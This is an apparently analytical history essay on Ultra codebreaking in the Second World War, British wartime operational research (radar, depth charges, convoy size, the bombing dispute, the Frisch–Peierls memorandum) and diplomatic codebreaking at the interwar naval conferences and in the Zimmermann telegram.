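The Germans suspected several times that someone was reading Enigma, but each time their experts decided this was impossible. The British encouraged other explanations by telling their pilots to say under interrogation that Britain had miraculous radar, and by letting captured U-boat men write home about it. Reports based on Ultra often named an imaginary agent, Boniface, as their source. The secrecy was so effective, according to Ratcliff, that as late as 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, insisted in print that Enigma had been secure. He argued in part that his own staff, who had been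 reading Allied messages, would have seen some mention of the break.

### Normandy

In June 1944 the Allies landed in Normandy in Operation Overlord. They already controlled the sea and the air, but they also needed to be sure that Germany could not bring up enough good divisions, especially armoured ones, to push them back into the sea. In mid-1943 the planners had set limits on the German strength they could accept.

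Ultra at first gave them no help with this, because German forces in France communicated by landline. Resistance groups, agents, captured documents and aerial photographs supplied the evidence that led the Allies to double the length of the invasion front in January 1944. Then Bletchley began reading more of the German traffic, including, from March, the Fish link between Berlin and the German commander in the west. Decrypted reports from Japanese diplomats in Berlin were almost as useful. In the second half of May, Ultra revealed that German reinforcements were moving into the Cherbourg peninsula, just in time for the Allies to change their plans for the landing at Utah beach.

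When the invasion fleet sailed, the Allies had identified and located 58 German divisions in the west. Hinsley found only two errors that mattered. The Allies knew that the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the Caen area, but not exactly where it was, and he blames this gap for their failure to take the city in the first two days. They also did not know that the 352nd Infantry Division was on the coast, where it delayed the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. If two gaps could do this much harm, a poor picture of all 58 divisions might have ruined the landing.

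The decrypts also showed that the Germans were still unsure where and when the invasion would come. The British had encouraged this uncertainty with false reports from captured German spies, and could check whether the Germans believed the reports by reading the German secret service's Enigma messages. Hinsley claimed in 1993 that reading this cipher had enabled the British to catch every spy who arrived. A letter reprinted in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* points out that spies began arriving in September 1940, more than a year before Bletchley first read it. The letter adds that Hinsley was speaking to a general audience and did not know the talk would be published.

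Bletchley read no German army messages during the critical first 48 hours after the Normandy landing. On 10 June, however, German air force messages revealed the location of the headquarters organising the main armoured counterattack, and Allied aircraft destroyed it the same day. Two days later the Americans learned from Ultra that the Germans would attack near Carentan, and they repulsed the attack.

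### Arnhem and the Ardennes

The Allies received more Ultra intelligence after Normandy but used it less well. In September 1944 they dropped airborne troops in the Netherlands to seize bridges as far as Arnhem, and the Germans defeated the troops at the last bridge. In December Germany surprised the Americans with a large offensive in the Ardennes. Hinsley thought the Allies might have avoided both setbacks if they had considered Ultra more carefully. Langhorne, summarising Hinsley's official history, says that before Arnhem Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery ignored warnings that Hitler meant to hold the Scheldt, the river leading to the port of Antwerp.

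The intelligence also had gaps. In mid-November, a month before the Ardennes offensive, Bletchley was breaking only 18 per cent of German army traffic, partly because the Germans had changed their radio call signs. Even so, Hinsley mainly criticised how commanders used the intelligence they had. He also thought the Allies could have shortened the war by bombing German oil plants harder, but they disagreed about what the intelligence on oil meant.

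### Hinsley's counterfactual

Hinsley did not think that Ultra had won the war. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with no help from it that he knew of, and the United States joined the war that December. He thought Germany was bound to lose after that, and he asked how much longer its defeat would have taken without Ultra.

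1. Without Ultra, Rommel takes Egypt in the summer of 1942. Britain then loses Malta too.
2. If the Allies go on fighting in North Africa, they need at least another year to conquer it. They finish in the summer of 1944 instead of May 1943, too late to invade France that year.
3. They might instead abandon the Mediterranean and prepare to cross the Channel. But without Ultra, U-boats have sunk far more ships in 1941 and again in the winter of 1942–43. The Allies eventually build enough ships and sink enough U-boats, but not in time for an invasion in 1944.
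4. An invasion in 1945 is harder than the real one. Germany has finished its coastal defences, is bombarding Britain with V-weapons, and has new types of submarine and jet aircraft. The Allies also lack Ultra's information on the German divisions. They probably wait until 1946.
5. After landing, they take longer to defeat Germany than the eleven months they really needed.

His estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war varied. In his 1992 lecture he suggested only that the invasion might have been delayed until 1946 without Ultra. In a 1993 talk he first said that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably four, but by the end he said that the war would have lasted about two years longer without it, perhaps three, possibly four. Langhorne, in a British Academy memoir of him, reports a lower estimate of "certainly one year" and perhaps as much as two.

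Without Ultra, some delay to the invasion seems very likely, because any one of several setbacks could have caused it. Even if Auchinleck had stopped Rommel, the Allies would have had fewer ships and known less about the defences in Normandy. A delay until 1946 is much less certain, since it assumes several setbacks that the Allies mostly failed to make up for. They might, for example, have sent long-range aircraft to the Atlantic earlier if they had been losing more ships. Hinsley admitted that they could have shortened the delay by taking resources from the Pacific.

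An even bigger problem is that a later invasion of France would not necessarily have meant a longer war. The Red Army inflicted 93 per cent of the German army's battle casualties between June 1941 and June 1944, according to *How the cold war froze the history of World War Two* (Reynolds, 2005). In the summer of 1944, while the Allies were fighting in Normandy, the Red Army advanced 500 miles in five weeks and virtually eliminated thirty German divisions. It might have reached Berlin before 1946 even without a landing in France.

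Hinsley replied that nobody can know what would have happened in the east. Germany could have moved divisions there if it had stopped expecting an invasion of France. The Soviets would also have lost some intelligence, because Britain had been sending them summaries of Ultra, disguised as reports from German officers. But they also had many agents and good air reconnaissance. Reynolds himself cautions against concluding that the Soviets won the war alone, since the western Allies were also fighting at sea and in the air.

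The United States had its first atomic bombs ready in the summer of 1945, about three months after Germany surrendered. When an audience member raised this in 1993, Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history could not take the bomb into account, though he thought the chances of its use against Germany would have been "quite high". Excluding the bomb is hard to reconcile with his own rule of changing as little of the real record as possible. The bomb project did not depend on Ultra, so removing Ultra should leave the bomb in place. It is uncertain whether a few bombs would have made Hitler's government surrender, but to keep fighting until 1947 or later, Germany would have had to withstand a growing number of them.

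### Ferris's lower estimate

Ferris had wide access to GCHQ's files for *Behind the Enigma*, his 2020 authorised history of the agency. The book describes a "cult of Bletchley" that has protected GCHQ's reputation. In a CNN interview reprinted by MyJoyOnline, he said that Bletchley had made victory easier and brought it forward by several months, and that any larger claim was "just unrealistic". He told the BBC that "intelligence never wins a war on its own". The BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* also reports his view that Germany had the advantage in codebreaking early in the war because British communications were so insecure.

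In *Behind the Enigma*, a commentary on his book, Ferris (2021) writes that signals intelligence did not guarantee victory in the Second World War but made it "much easier to achieve". He recalls that General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander in western Europe, thanked the codebreakers for saving thousands of lives. Ferris also credits signals intelligence with making Britain's victory in the Falklands possible.

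In these interviews Ferris did not explain how he arrived at his figure of several months, so it is harder to check than Hinsley's. But it fits better with the Soviet advance and the atomic bomb, both of which make a delay of two to four years unlikely. An estimate of between a few months and a year seems most reasonable. Neither man thinks Germany would have won without Ultra, so it was not decisive for the war as a whole, though it probably was for the defence of Egypt in 1942.

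The length of the war may also be the wrong measure of Ultra's effect. If the Red Army had defeated Germany while the western Allies were still waiting to cross the Channel, the war might have ended at about the same time, but with Soviet troops much farther west.

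## Scientific advisers and operational research in wartime Britain

Ultra gave British commanders facts about the enemy that they could hardly have got any other way. Britain's scientific advisers worked mostly with facts the armed forces already had, such as attack reports and convoy records, and advised commanders how to act on them. The advisers could not give orders, which makes them the closest historical match to an advisor who only answers questions.

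Three of these advisers were particularly influential. Henry Tizard was a chemist who ran Imperial College in London. Patrick Blackett was a physicist who had fought at the battle of Jutland as a young naval officer. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, was Churchill's friend and personal adviser.

### Radar and the Tizard Committee

In the early 1930s Britain had no good way to detect bombers before they arrived. A committee of government scientists had reported in 1928 that listening for their engines was the only method with any hope of success. Late in 1934 the Air Ministry set up a new committee, chaired by Tizard and including Blackett, to see whether recent science could help.

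Robert Watson-Watt, who used radio waves to study the upper atmosphere, thought that radio could also locate aircraft. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), his small team began experiments on a disused airfield in May 1935, with £12,300 for the first year. By the end of July they could detect a known aircraft 39 miles away. By 1938 five radar stations were ready in south-east England.

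Radar stations measured an aircraft's distance well but its direction badly, so two stations might report the same raid in different places. Staff in a filter room combined these reports into a single track. Scientists found that the best method was to draw a circle around each station at the distance it reported and mark the point at sea where the two circles crossed. The filter room then passed the track to operations rooms, where controllers directed the fighters.

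In 1936, before most of the radar stations existed, Tizard had a group of RAF officers and one scientist start practising interceptions at Biggin Hill. They took 18 months to two years to work out the technique. Other scientists watched controllers at work during air exercises and suggested improvements. In 1938 people began to call this kind of work operational research, meaning that scientists use data and mathematics to improve how existing forces and equipment are used. The scientists also learned that RAF observers with six months of daily practice operated the radar better than they did.

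Germany also had working radar when the war began, so Britain's advantage in 1940 lay mainly in how it used radar reports. The Air Ministry history credits the Biggin Hill technique with winning the Battle of Britain, but there the air force was praising its own work, and German mistakes and British aircraft production also mattered. Radar was still probably decisive, because without early warning the RAF would have had to keep fighters constantly on patrol, and it did not have enough of them. It therefore gained a great deal from knowing where to send the fighters it had.

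### Setting depth charges

Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that protected shipping, made Blackett its scientific adviser in March 1941. The research group he formed there never had more than about 25 members.

The command's aircraft were finding U-boats but seldom sinking them. E. J. Williams, a physicist in the group, analysed the attacks made up to August 1941. About 1 per cent had definitely sunk the U-boat, another 2.5 per cent had probably done so, and 15 per cent had caused some damage.

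Aircraft crews dropped depth charges in a line, usually set to explode 100 to 150 feet down. McCue explains in a review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War* that this setting was an estimate of how deep a U-boat could go in the 50 seconds that passed, on average, between its disappearance and the aircraft's arrival overhead.

Williams saw that this average was a poor guide. A U-boat that had been under for 50 seconds could also have turned in any direction, so the aircrew had little idea where to aim. But in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so the aircrew knew where it was. These attacks failed because a 250-pound depth charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet, and the charges were exploding far beneath the U-boats.

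He estimated that a U-boat at or just below the surface was potentially about ten times as good a target as one that had been under for longer. Suppose a deep setting has a chance q of sinking a long-submerged U-boat, a shallow setting has a chance 10q of sinking a visible one, and each setting is useless against the other kind. In 100 attacks, 60 on long-submerged U-boats and 40 on visible ones, the deep setting would sink 60q U-boats and the shallow setting 400q, nearly seven times as many.

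The change took about a year. According to Lancaster University's account of the work, the setting came down to 50 feet by the end of 1941, although fuse errors made some charges explode at around 65 feet. A fuse that worked at 25 feet arrived in July 1942. In the second half of that year, 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat, and by 1944 about 40 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats did.

The rise from 1 to 7 per cent is close to what the simple calculation predicts, but some of it came from Torpex, a better explosive that the research group had also pressed for and that reached Coastal Command in April 1942. The chance of catching part of a U-boat inside the lethal sphere grows with the cube of the radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius raises the chance by about 73 per cent.

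The shallow setting was essential against surfaced U-boats, but it cannot explain the whole rise to 40 per cent, because later gains had other causes. An effective low-level bombsight came into use in mid-1943. Walton, in a study of Coastal Command, notes that in April 1943 U-boats began staying on the surface to fight back with anti-aircraft guns. The RAF lost aircraft as a result, but it had more visible targets.

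The group improved many other routines. In 1941 aircraft sent to protect distant convoys failed to meet them nearly 80 per cent of the time, and the scientists worked out better search patterns. They also found that at least 60 per cent of the U-boats sighted up to May 1941 had seen the aircraft first. The aircraft's black night-bomber paint stood out against a cloudy sky, so the group recommended white undersides. Walton credits the white paint with a 20 per cent improvement in catching U-boats on the surface. The idea of lighter paint did not come only from the scientists, since one of the command's own units had already asked to try light blue.

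A paper of December 1939 had pointed out before Williams did that many U-boats were near the surface when aircraft attacked, but the standard depth-charge setting stayed the same. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* recounts a similar case from the First World War, in which a naval reserve officer named Appleyard, an electrical engineer in peacetime, analysed the defence of convoys mathematically. His work appeared in print early in 1918, but nobody acted on it. Blackett's group probably succeeded because it worked at headquarters, where its members saw new reports as they came in and could keep arguing with the officers who made the decisions.

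### The size of convoys

British imports fell from 68 million tons in 1939 to 26 million in 1941, according to the historian Baxter. Blackett moved to the Admiralty in January 1942 to measure how well ships and aircraft protected convoys. He found that large convoys lost about as many ships as small ones, so a ship was safer in a large convoy, contrary to Royal Navy doctrine.

American data show the same pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, part of a US Navy study, examines 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column of the table divides the losses by the midpoint of each size range.

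| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The large convoys had hardly any more escorts than the small ones, so stronger protection does not explain the result. One reason is that a U-boat could fire only a few torpedoes at a time, and each could cross only three or four columns of ships before it ran out of range. Extra columns on the far side therefore gave the U-boat no more ships to hit.

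Combining convoys also made the escorts more effective, as another analyst later explained with some geometry. Ships in convoy keep a fixed distance apart, so each takes up the same area of sea. If N ships each take up an area a, and the convoy is roughly circular, then:

Area = aN

Perimeter = 2√(πaN)

A convoy's merchant ships fill its area, but the escorts only have to guard the perimeter. If the Navy merges four equal-sized convoys with six escorts each, the new convoy has 24 escorts and four times the area of each old one, but only twice the perimeter. The escorts can therefore sail twice as close together, which makes it harder for a U-boat to get between them.

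If a convoy of N ships loses L ships on average, whatever its size, the share lost is L/N, so tripling the convoy's size cuts the risk to each ship to a third. The true gain may be a little smaller, because a large convoy is easier to find. The American study assumes that the distance at which a U-boat can detect a convoy grows with the cube root of N. If losses per convoy grew at that rate too, the share lost would fall as 1/N^(2/3), and tripling the size would cut the risk by about half. The losses in the table grow more slowly than that, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

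Blackett knew the change was drastic, and before recommending it he asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. The Navy accepted his advice. McCue says that losses then fell dramatically, but long-range aircraft, better radar and more escorts were arriving at about the same time, and there is no good way to separate the effects. In July 1944 a convoy of more than 150 merchant ships crossed without loss, but by then the U-boats had long since lost the battle for the convoy routes.

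The advantage of large convoys also depended on how the Germans attacked. U-boat captains usually tried to get past the escorts and attack individual ships at close range. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, consider what would have happened if groups of U-boats had stayed outside the escorts and fired long-range torpedoes into the convoy as a whole. A convoy with four times as many ships is only twice as wide, so from the side its ships look twice as densely packed. Each torpedo is then about twice as likely to hit a ship, and the escorts are in the wrong place to prevent it.

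They tested this with a computer simulation of convoy SC107, which lost 15 ships to a pack of 14 U-boats in November 1942. In the simulation, 16 U-boats firing together sank 29 ships, or 1.81 per U-boat instead of 1.07. The simulation assumes that the escorts notice nothing before the first torpedoes hit, which was reasonable for SC107 but would soon have become unrealistic as escorts got better radar. It also assumes that two groups of U-boats could coordinate their attack at night in the Atlantic. Even so, the danger was real enough that British naval analysts wrote papers on such tactics during the war.

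The Germans never adopted these tactics. They had no operational research organisation like Britain's, and Lloyd and colleagues also blame Dönitz's habit of commanding from the shore and the Nazi cult of the individual U-boat ace. Blackett's advice was right against the Germans, but a better-advised enemy could have made it much less valuable.

Blackett later observed that in most important cases the research groups had found the vital problem themselves. The Admiralty had asked him about escorts and aircraft, not convoy size. If he had answered only what he was asked, he might never have made his most useful recommendation. McCue notes that the Americans worked differently, starting from a mathematical theory and then looking for data, but they also found that their best questions were ones they had not been assigned.

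### The dispute over bombing German housing

A heavy bomber could protect convoys or attack Germany, and Blackett tried to compare the two. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) gives his figures for convoys, which lost 75 ships in 43 days without air cover (1.74 a day) and 24 ships in 38 days with it (0.63 a day). Air cover saved about 1.1 ships a day and required 3.9 flights a day. A Liberator bomber lasted about 45 flights over the Atlantic, so at this rate each one would save about 13 ships.

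That is too high for an average Liberator. The US Navy study, which has nearly identical figures, counts only days when U-boats were already in contact with a convoy, whereas many patrols protected convoys that no U-boat had found. But saving even three or four ships, with their crews and cargoes, would have been well worth one aircraft.

The results of bombing Germany were much harder to measure. Until the RAF fitted cameras to its bombers, it relied mainly on what the crews said they had hit. In 1941 Lindemann had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant on his staff, check 633 photographs taken on raids that June and July. The Butt Report, dated 18 August, found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the figure was one in ten.

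According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, Blackett's group also estimated that the raids were killing about 400 Germans a month, with the loss of about 400 airmen. German records later suggested that only about half that many Germans were killed.

Bombers that could not find a factory could still find a large city. In February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, and on 30 March Lindemann sent Churchill a short paper on what this could achieve. German raids on British cities had made 100 to 200 people homeless for each ton of bombs. A new British bomber would make about 14 flights before it was lost and drop about 40 tons in all. Britain expected to have 10,000 more bombers by the middle of 1943. Lindemann assumed that half of their bombs would land on built-up areas. At the lower rate of 100 people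 per ton, this gives:

10,000 × 40 × ½ × 100 = 20 million people

The plan would make homeless most of the about 22 million people who lived in the 58 largest German towns. Lindemann wrote that there was little doubt this would "break the spirit of the people".

Tizard thought Lindemann's estimate of the destruction was about five times too high. He expected 7,000 bombers, not 10,000, and only about a quarter of the bombs to land where Lindemann wanted them. Blackett, working separately, thought the estimate was six times too high. He noticed that Lindemann had counted all the bombs each new aircraft would drop in its lifetime as if it would drop them all by the middle of 1943, although a bomber built that June would have dropped few of them by then.

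Postwar surveys showed that even Blackett had overestimated the effect of bombing. American investigators estimated that bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless by 1945. Bomber Command alone had dropped more than 400,000 tons on German towns, twice as much as Lindemann's calculation required, so each ton had made fewer than 20 people homeless, compared with his estimate of 100 to 200. The comparison is rough, because many later bombs fell on streets already in ruins. The investigators also found that bombing had depressed German civilians but had not stopped most of them from working. German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944.

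### Why Churchill believed Lindemann

Churchill could not easily judge which scientist had the better estimate, so whom he trusted mattered a great deal. He had been friends with Lindemann since the early 1920s. Lindemann could explain a technical subject to him on a single page, and during the war he ran a statistical office for the Prime Minister.

Tizard had no such access, and he and Lindemann had been enemies for years. Lindemann had joined the Tizard Committee in 1935 with Churchill's support and quarrelled with the others over priorities. Blackett and another member resigned the next year, and the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann. When Churchill became Prime Minister in 1940, Lindemann's influence grew and Tizard's shrank. Tizard's criticism reached the right people, but they did not accept it, a failure at the stage Keegan calls acceptance.

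Commanders also resented scientists who went beyond technical questions. Air Marshal John Slessor opposed Blackett and Williams when they recommended sending more bombers to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. He wrote later that nobody could forecast the result of a battle "by doing sums". McCue judges that the scientists' predictions about the Bay were more right than wrong, but says their analyses had little effect on how Britain divided its bombers. The division improved only when the Americans insisted on how the RAF should use American-built bombers. A new depth setting took few resources and threatened nobody's plans, but moving bombers to the Atlantic would have taken them from commanders who believed they could win the war by bombing Germany.

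The novelist C. P. Snow, who had recruited scientists for the government during the war, made the quarrel famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960, published the next year as *Science and Government*. Snow presented Tizard as the wiser man and warned against giving a single scientist so much power over a leader who could not check his advice. He also recalled that people treated Tizard as a defeatist for questioning the bombing.

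Lindemann's friends and former colleagues, including the physicist R. V. Jones, thought this was unfair. The directive to bomb cities was about six weeks older than Lindemann's paper, and the Air Staff wanted the campaign anyway. Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany in 1942. Lindemann had started the inquiry that exposed how inaccurate the bombers were, so he had not hidden the problem. Tizard himself wrote to Lindemann that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy, but doubted whether Britain could carry it out on a large enough scale to be decisive. The government also asked a judge, John Singleton, for an independent opinion. He reported in May that Germany might not withstand 12 to 18 months of heavier bombing if the Soviet Union held out.

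Snow's critics also defended Lindemann's record on radar. They said he had supported it and had fallen out with Tizard because he wanted the committee to give more attention to other ideas, such as aerial mines.

The defence makes it likely that the bombing campaign would have gone ahead without Lindemann, but it does not excuse his forecast. The Admiralty was asking for long-range aircraft that spring, and his paper helped the bomber force keep them. If Churchill had accepted Tizard's figures, the most likely result would have been a somewhat smaller bombing campaign against cities and better protection for convoys in 1942.

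### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Lindemann's advice was better on the atomic bomb. The British project began in March 1940 with a memorandum of a few pages by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham.

Physicists knew that a uranium nucleus could split and release neutrons, which might then split other nuclei in a chain reaction. But most thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, far too much for an aircraft to carry. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Frisch and Peierls asked what would happen if someone separated out the rare form, uranium-235.

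Fission releases neutrons throughout a sphere of uranium, but they escape only through its surface. The volume grows with the cube of the radius and the surface with the square, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Above a critical size, the chain reaction grows until the sphere explodes. Frisch and Peierls calculated that only about 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough to reach this size, and that a five-kilogram bomb would be as powerful as several thousand tons of dynamite.

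Their estimate of the critical mass was far too low; the true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. An aircraft could still carry that much, so the mistake did not affect the main conclusion. They also pointed out that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon, that Germany might be working on it, and that the only effective reply would be the threat of a similar bomb.

Their professor, Mark Oliphant, passed the memorandum to Tizard, and a committee of physicists, known as MAUD, formed to examine it. In July 1941 the committee concluded that Britain could build a bomb in time to affect the war. Tizard doubted this. Lindemann advised Churchill to go ahead, and Churchill agreed in August. Tizard, who had made the better estimate of bombing, was more mistaken than Lindemann about the atomic bomb, although he was right that Britain could not build one on its own during the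 war.

The British sent MAUD's findings to Lyman Briggs, the official in charge of American uranium research, but he locked them in his safe. Oliphant discovered this when he visited the United States in August 1941, and he met with the leading American physicists to persuade them himself. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October.

From then on, the main difficulty was industrial. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so separating them takes enormous plants and a great deal of electricity. The Manhattan Project, which began in 1942, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion, or about $28 billion in 2025 prices. More than 90 per cent of the money went on building factories and producing the material for the bombs. The bomb the Americans dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, nearly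 five and a half years after the memorandum, contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

The memorandum probably affected when the first bombs were ready. American physicists would have reached the same conclusion eventually, but before the British report their government had treated the subject as a minor research project. If the Americans had started even six months later, they would probably have had no bomb to use against Japan in August 1945.

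Britain had received the advice first but could not spare the factories and workers to act on it in wartime. It merged its work with the American project under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. After the war the United States stopped sharing its atomic secrets, and in January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb. Some of the scientists they relied on had helped to design the American bombs. They still had to wait for new reactors to produce plutonium, and Britain did not test its first bomb until October 1952.

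## Codebreaking in diplomacy and negotiation

A diplomat who reads the other side's secret messages can get better terms without military action. Governments usually tell their negotiators the worst terms they may accept, and when a conference meets far from home, these instructions often travel by telegram. An opponent who can read the telegrams knows how much the other side is willing to concede.

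Suppose a government wants to lease a naval harbour. It thinks the owner's lowest acceptable rent is either $50 million or $60 million a year, with equal probability. It can make one final offer, and if the owner refuses, it will have to rent a similar harbour elsewhere for $80 million. An offer of $60 million always succeeds. An offer of $50 million succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the government paying $80 million, so it would pay $65 million on average. The government therefore offers $60 million. If it could decrypt the owner's instructions, it would offer exactly the minimum and pay $55 million on average, so the decrypts are worth $5 million a year.

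The saving depends on the government having another harbour available. If it has none and the owner knows this, the owner can refuse any "final" offer and wait for the government to come back. The government then pays whatever the owner asks, with or without the decrypts.

The saving also disappears if the owner suspects that someone is reading its telegrams. The owner can then cable a false minimum of $60 million and send the real one by courier. A bolder owner might cable $75 million, and a government that believed this would pay $15 million more than if it had not read the telegrams.

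Real diplomatic decrypts are seldom this useful. Ferris (2015) writes in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* that they more often give first-rate information on third-rate issues. He thinks they help most directly in bargaining, when every party has to act on the same questions.

### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the other delegations at the opening session by proposing to scrap many battleships and stop building new ones. The United States and Britain would each keep ten tons of these ships for every six of Japan's, but Japan wanted seven. American and Japanese naval officers thought the difference might decide a war between their countries.

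Hughes was receiving decrypts of Japan's telegrams from Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk who ran a small codebreaking bureau in New York. NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* recounts that in 1919, although nobody on his staff knew Japanese, he promised to solve the Japanese diplomatic code within a year or resign, and that he solved it in five months.

On 28 November Tokyo sent new instructions to Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the head of its delegation. It wanted to "avoid any clash with Great Britain and America", and he could accept 10:6 if pressed. Yardley's staff decoded the message on 2 December. Hughes kept insisting on 10:6, and Japan accepted it that month. Yardley later compared the advantage to seeing an opponent's hole card in stud poker.

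But Hughes had been insisting on 10:6 before he saw the decrypt. In a November telegram, which the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he called the ratio "essential". He argued that it was generous, because existing fleets, including ships under construction, were nearer to 10:5. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) concludes that Hughes mainly used the decrypts to confirm a plan he had made before the conference.

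The Japanese also revealed their position in conversation. On 2 December, the day Yardley's staff decoded the message, Kato told Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, that he believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, then asked them how he could justify 60 per cent to the Japanese public. A few days later the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that the foreign minister was "yielding on ratio" as part of a wider agreement (*The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*). The *New York Times* had also guessed how low Japan would go.

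In return, Kato asked the United States not to strengthen its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered similar restraint on some Japanese islands. The treaty included a freeze that covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. Japan also kept the Mutsu, a new battleship that the American plan would have scrapped. In 1936 a State Department official reviewed the minutes and found that the United States had agreed to the freeze "largely by way of concession to Japan", as Pell recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

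The freeze made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. The United States may have given up little in practice, though, because Congress might never have paid for the bases. At the same 1936 meeting, an American admiral pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them.

Japan would probably have accepted 10:6 without the decrypt, as long as Hughes held out for it. Britain and the United States both wanted that ratio, and Japan had the most to lose if the building race continued. But the decrypt made it much safer for Hughes to refuse a compromise such as 10:6.5. Ferris also doubts that Japan lost the bargain, since it scrapped far fewer ships than Britain or the United States. Britain and Japan then kept building, while the United States built so few new ships that the real ratio between the British, American and Japanese navies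 moved from 5:5:3 to nearly 5:4:3.

Britain had better codebreakers than Yardley but learned less about the conference. Its Government Code and Cypher School, the organisation that later moved to Bletchley Park, could read the main American and Japanese codes. But the most important Japanese telegrams crossed the Pacific and North America on cables that Britain could not tap. Hughes had settled American policy at home, so he had no need to cable it, but his surprise proposal forced the British and Japanese delegations to consult their capitals. Ferris sees this as a way to help one's own codebreakers, by holding the conference at home and opening it with a proposal for which the visitors have no instructions.

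### Geneva and London

At the next naval conference, in Geneva in 1927, Britain read both American and Japanese telegrams, but the conference still failed. Britain wanted more cruisers than Congress would pay to match, and the Americans would not accept a smaller fleet than Britain's. Knowing the other side's minimum was little use to Britain because no agreement would have satisfied both sides.

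At the London Naval Conference in 1930, Britain could intercept every delegation's telegrams. The civilians and naval officers in the Japanese delegation were reporting to Tokyo separately and hiding messages from each other, so for several weeks the British understood each group better than the other group did.

The Americans wanted 18 heavy cruisers to Japan's 12, while Japan wanted a ratio closer to 70 per cent. Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, knew from the decrypts that politicians in Tokyo wanted a deal and were prepared to make their admirals accept one. He quietly steered the two sides towards a compromise in which the Americans would delay their last three cruisers until the end of the treaty period. The United States kept its 18 ships on paper, but Japan would have nearly 70 per cent while the treaty lasted. The Americans never suspected Craigie's part in this. Ferris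 thinks Craigie might have managed it without the codebreakers, since the solution was fairly obvious, but with much more difficulty.

The decrypts also caused a false alarm. In March the codebreakers solved a telegram from early February in which the Japanese navy ministry had insisted on a real 70 per cent and seemed ready to wreck the conference to get it. The British were also reading about a French diplomat in Tokyo who was encouraging Japan to resist, and they feared that the French and Japanese navies were working together. But the diplomat was acting without authority, and the Japanese foreign minister had rejected his advice. Ferris observes that because decrypts look so reliable, they can make a weak threat seem serious.

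Britain and the United States then pressed the Japanese government to accept the compromise. The pressure irritated the ministers they were trying to help and changed nothing.

Britain made its worst mistake before the conference began, when Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, agreed to scrap more warships than any other country because he hoped to win American support for disarmament in Europe. Craigie used excellent intelligence to carry out a policy that Ferris considers mediocre. MacDonald knew other governments' aims from the decrypts, but he also needed better judgment about which aims Britain should pursue.

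### The Zimmermann telegram

Hughes and Craigie could use decrypts without showing them to anyone, but a decrypt Britain had in 1917 was valuable mainly if the American public could read it.

On 16 January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico. Germany was about to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning, which might bring the United States into the First World War. If the United States joined the war, Germany would help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office, intercepted and decoded the telegram.

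Britain badly wanted the United States to enter the war, but publishing the Zimmermann Telegram could reveal to Germany that Room 40 was reading its codes. It could also reveal to the Americans that Britain was tapping their diplomatic cable, which the United States had allowed Germany to use. Britain also had to convince the Americans that the telegram was genuine.

Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* describes how the British shared the Zimmermann Telegram with the Americans while concealing how they had obtained it. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City in an older code, which the British were willing to reveal they had broken. They bribed a telegraph company employee in Mexico for a copy. They then gave the Americans details of the code so that the Americans could find the same message in an American company's records and check it themselves.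 The two governments made up a story for the public that a British agent had stolen a readable copy in Mexico.

According to the Defense Department's *The Zimmermann Telegram*, Britain held the telegram back for more than two weeks, hoping the submarine campaign alone would bring the United States into the war. It gave the telegram to the American ambassador on 22 February. Newspapers published it on 1 March, and Zimmermann soon admitted he had sent it.

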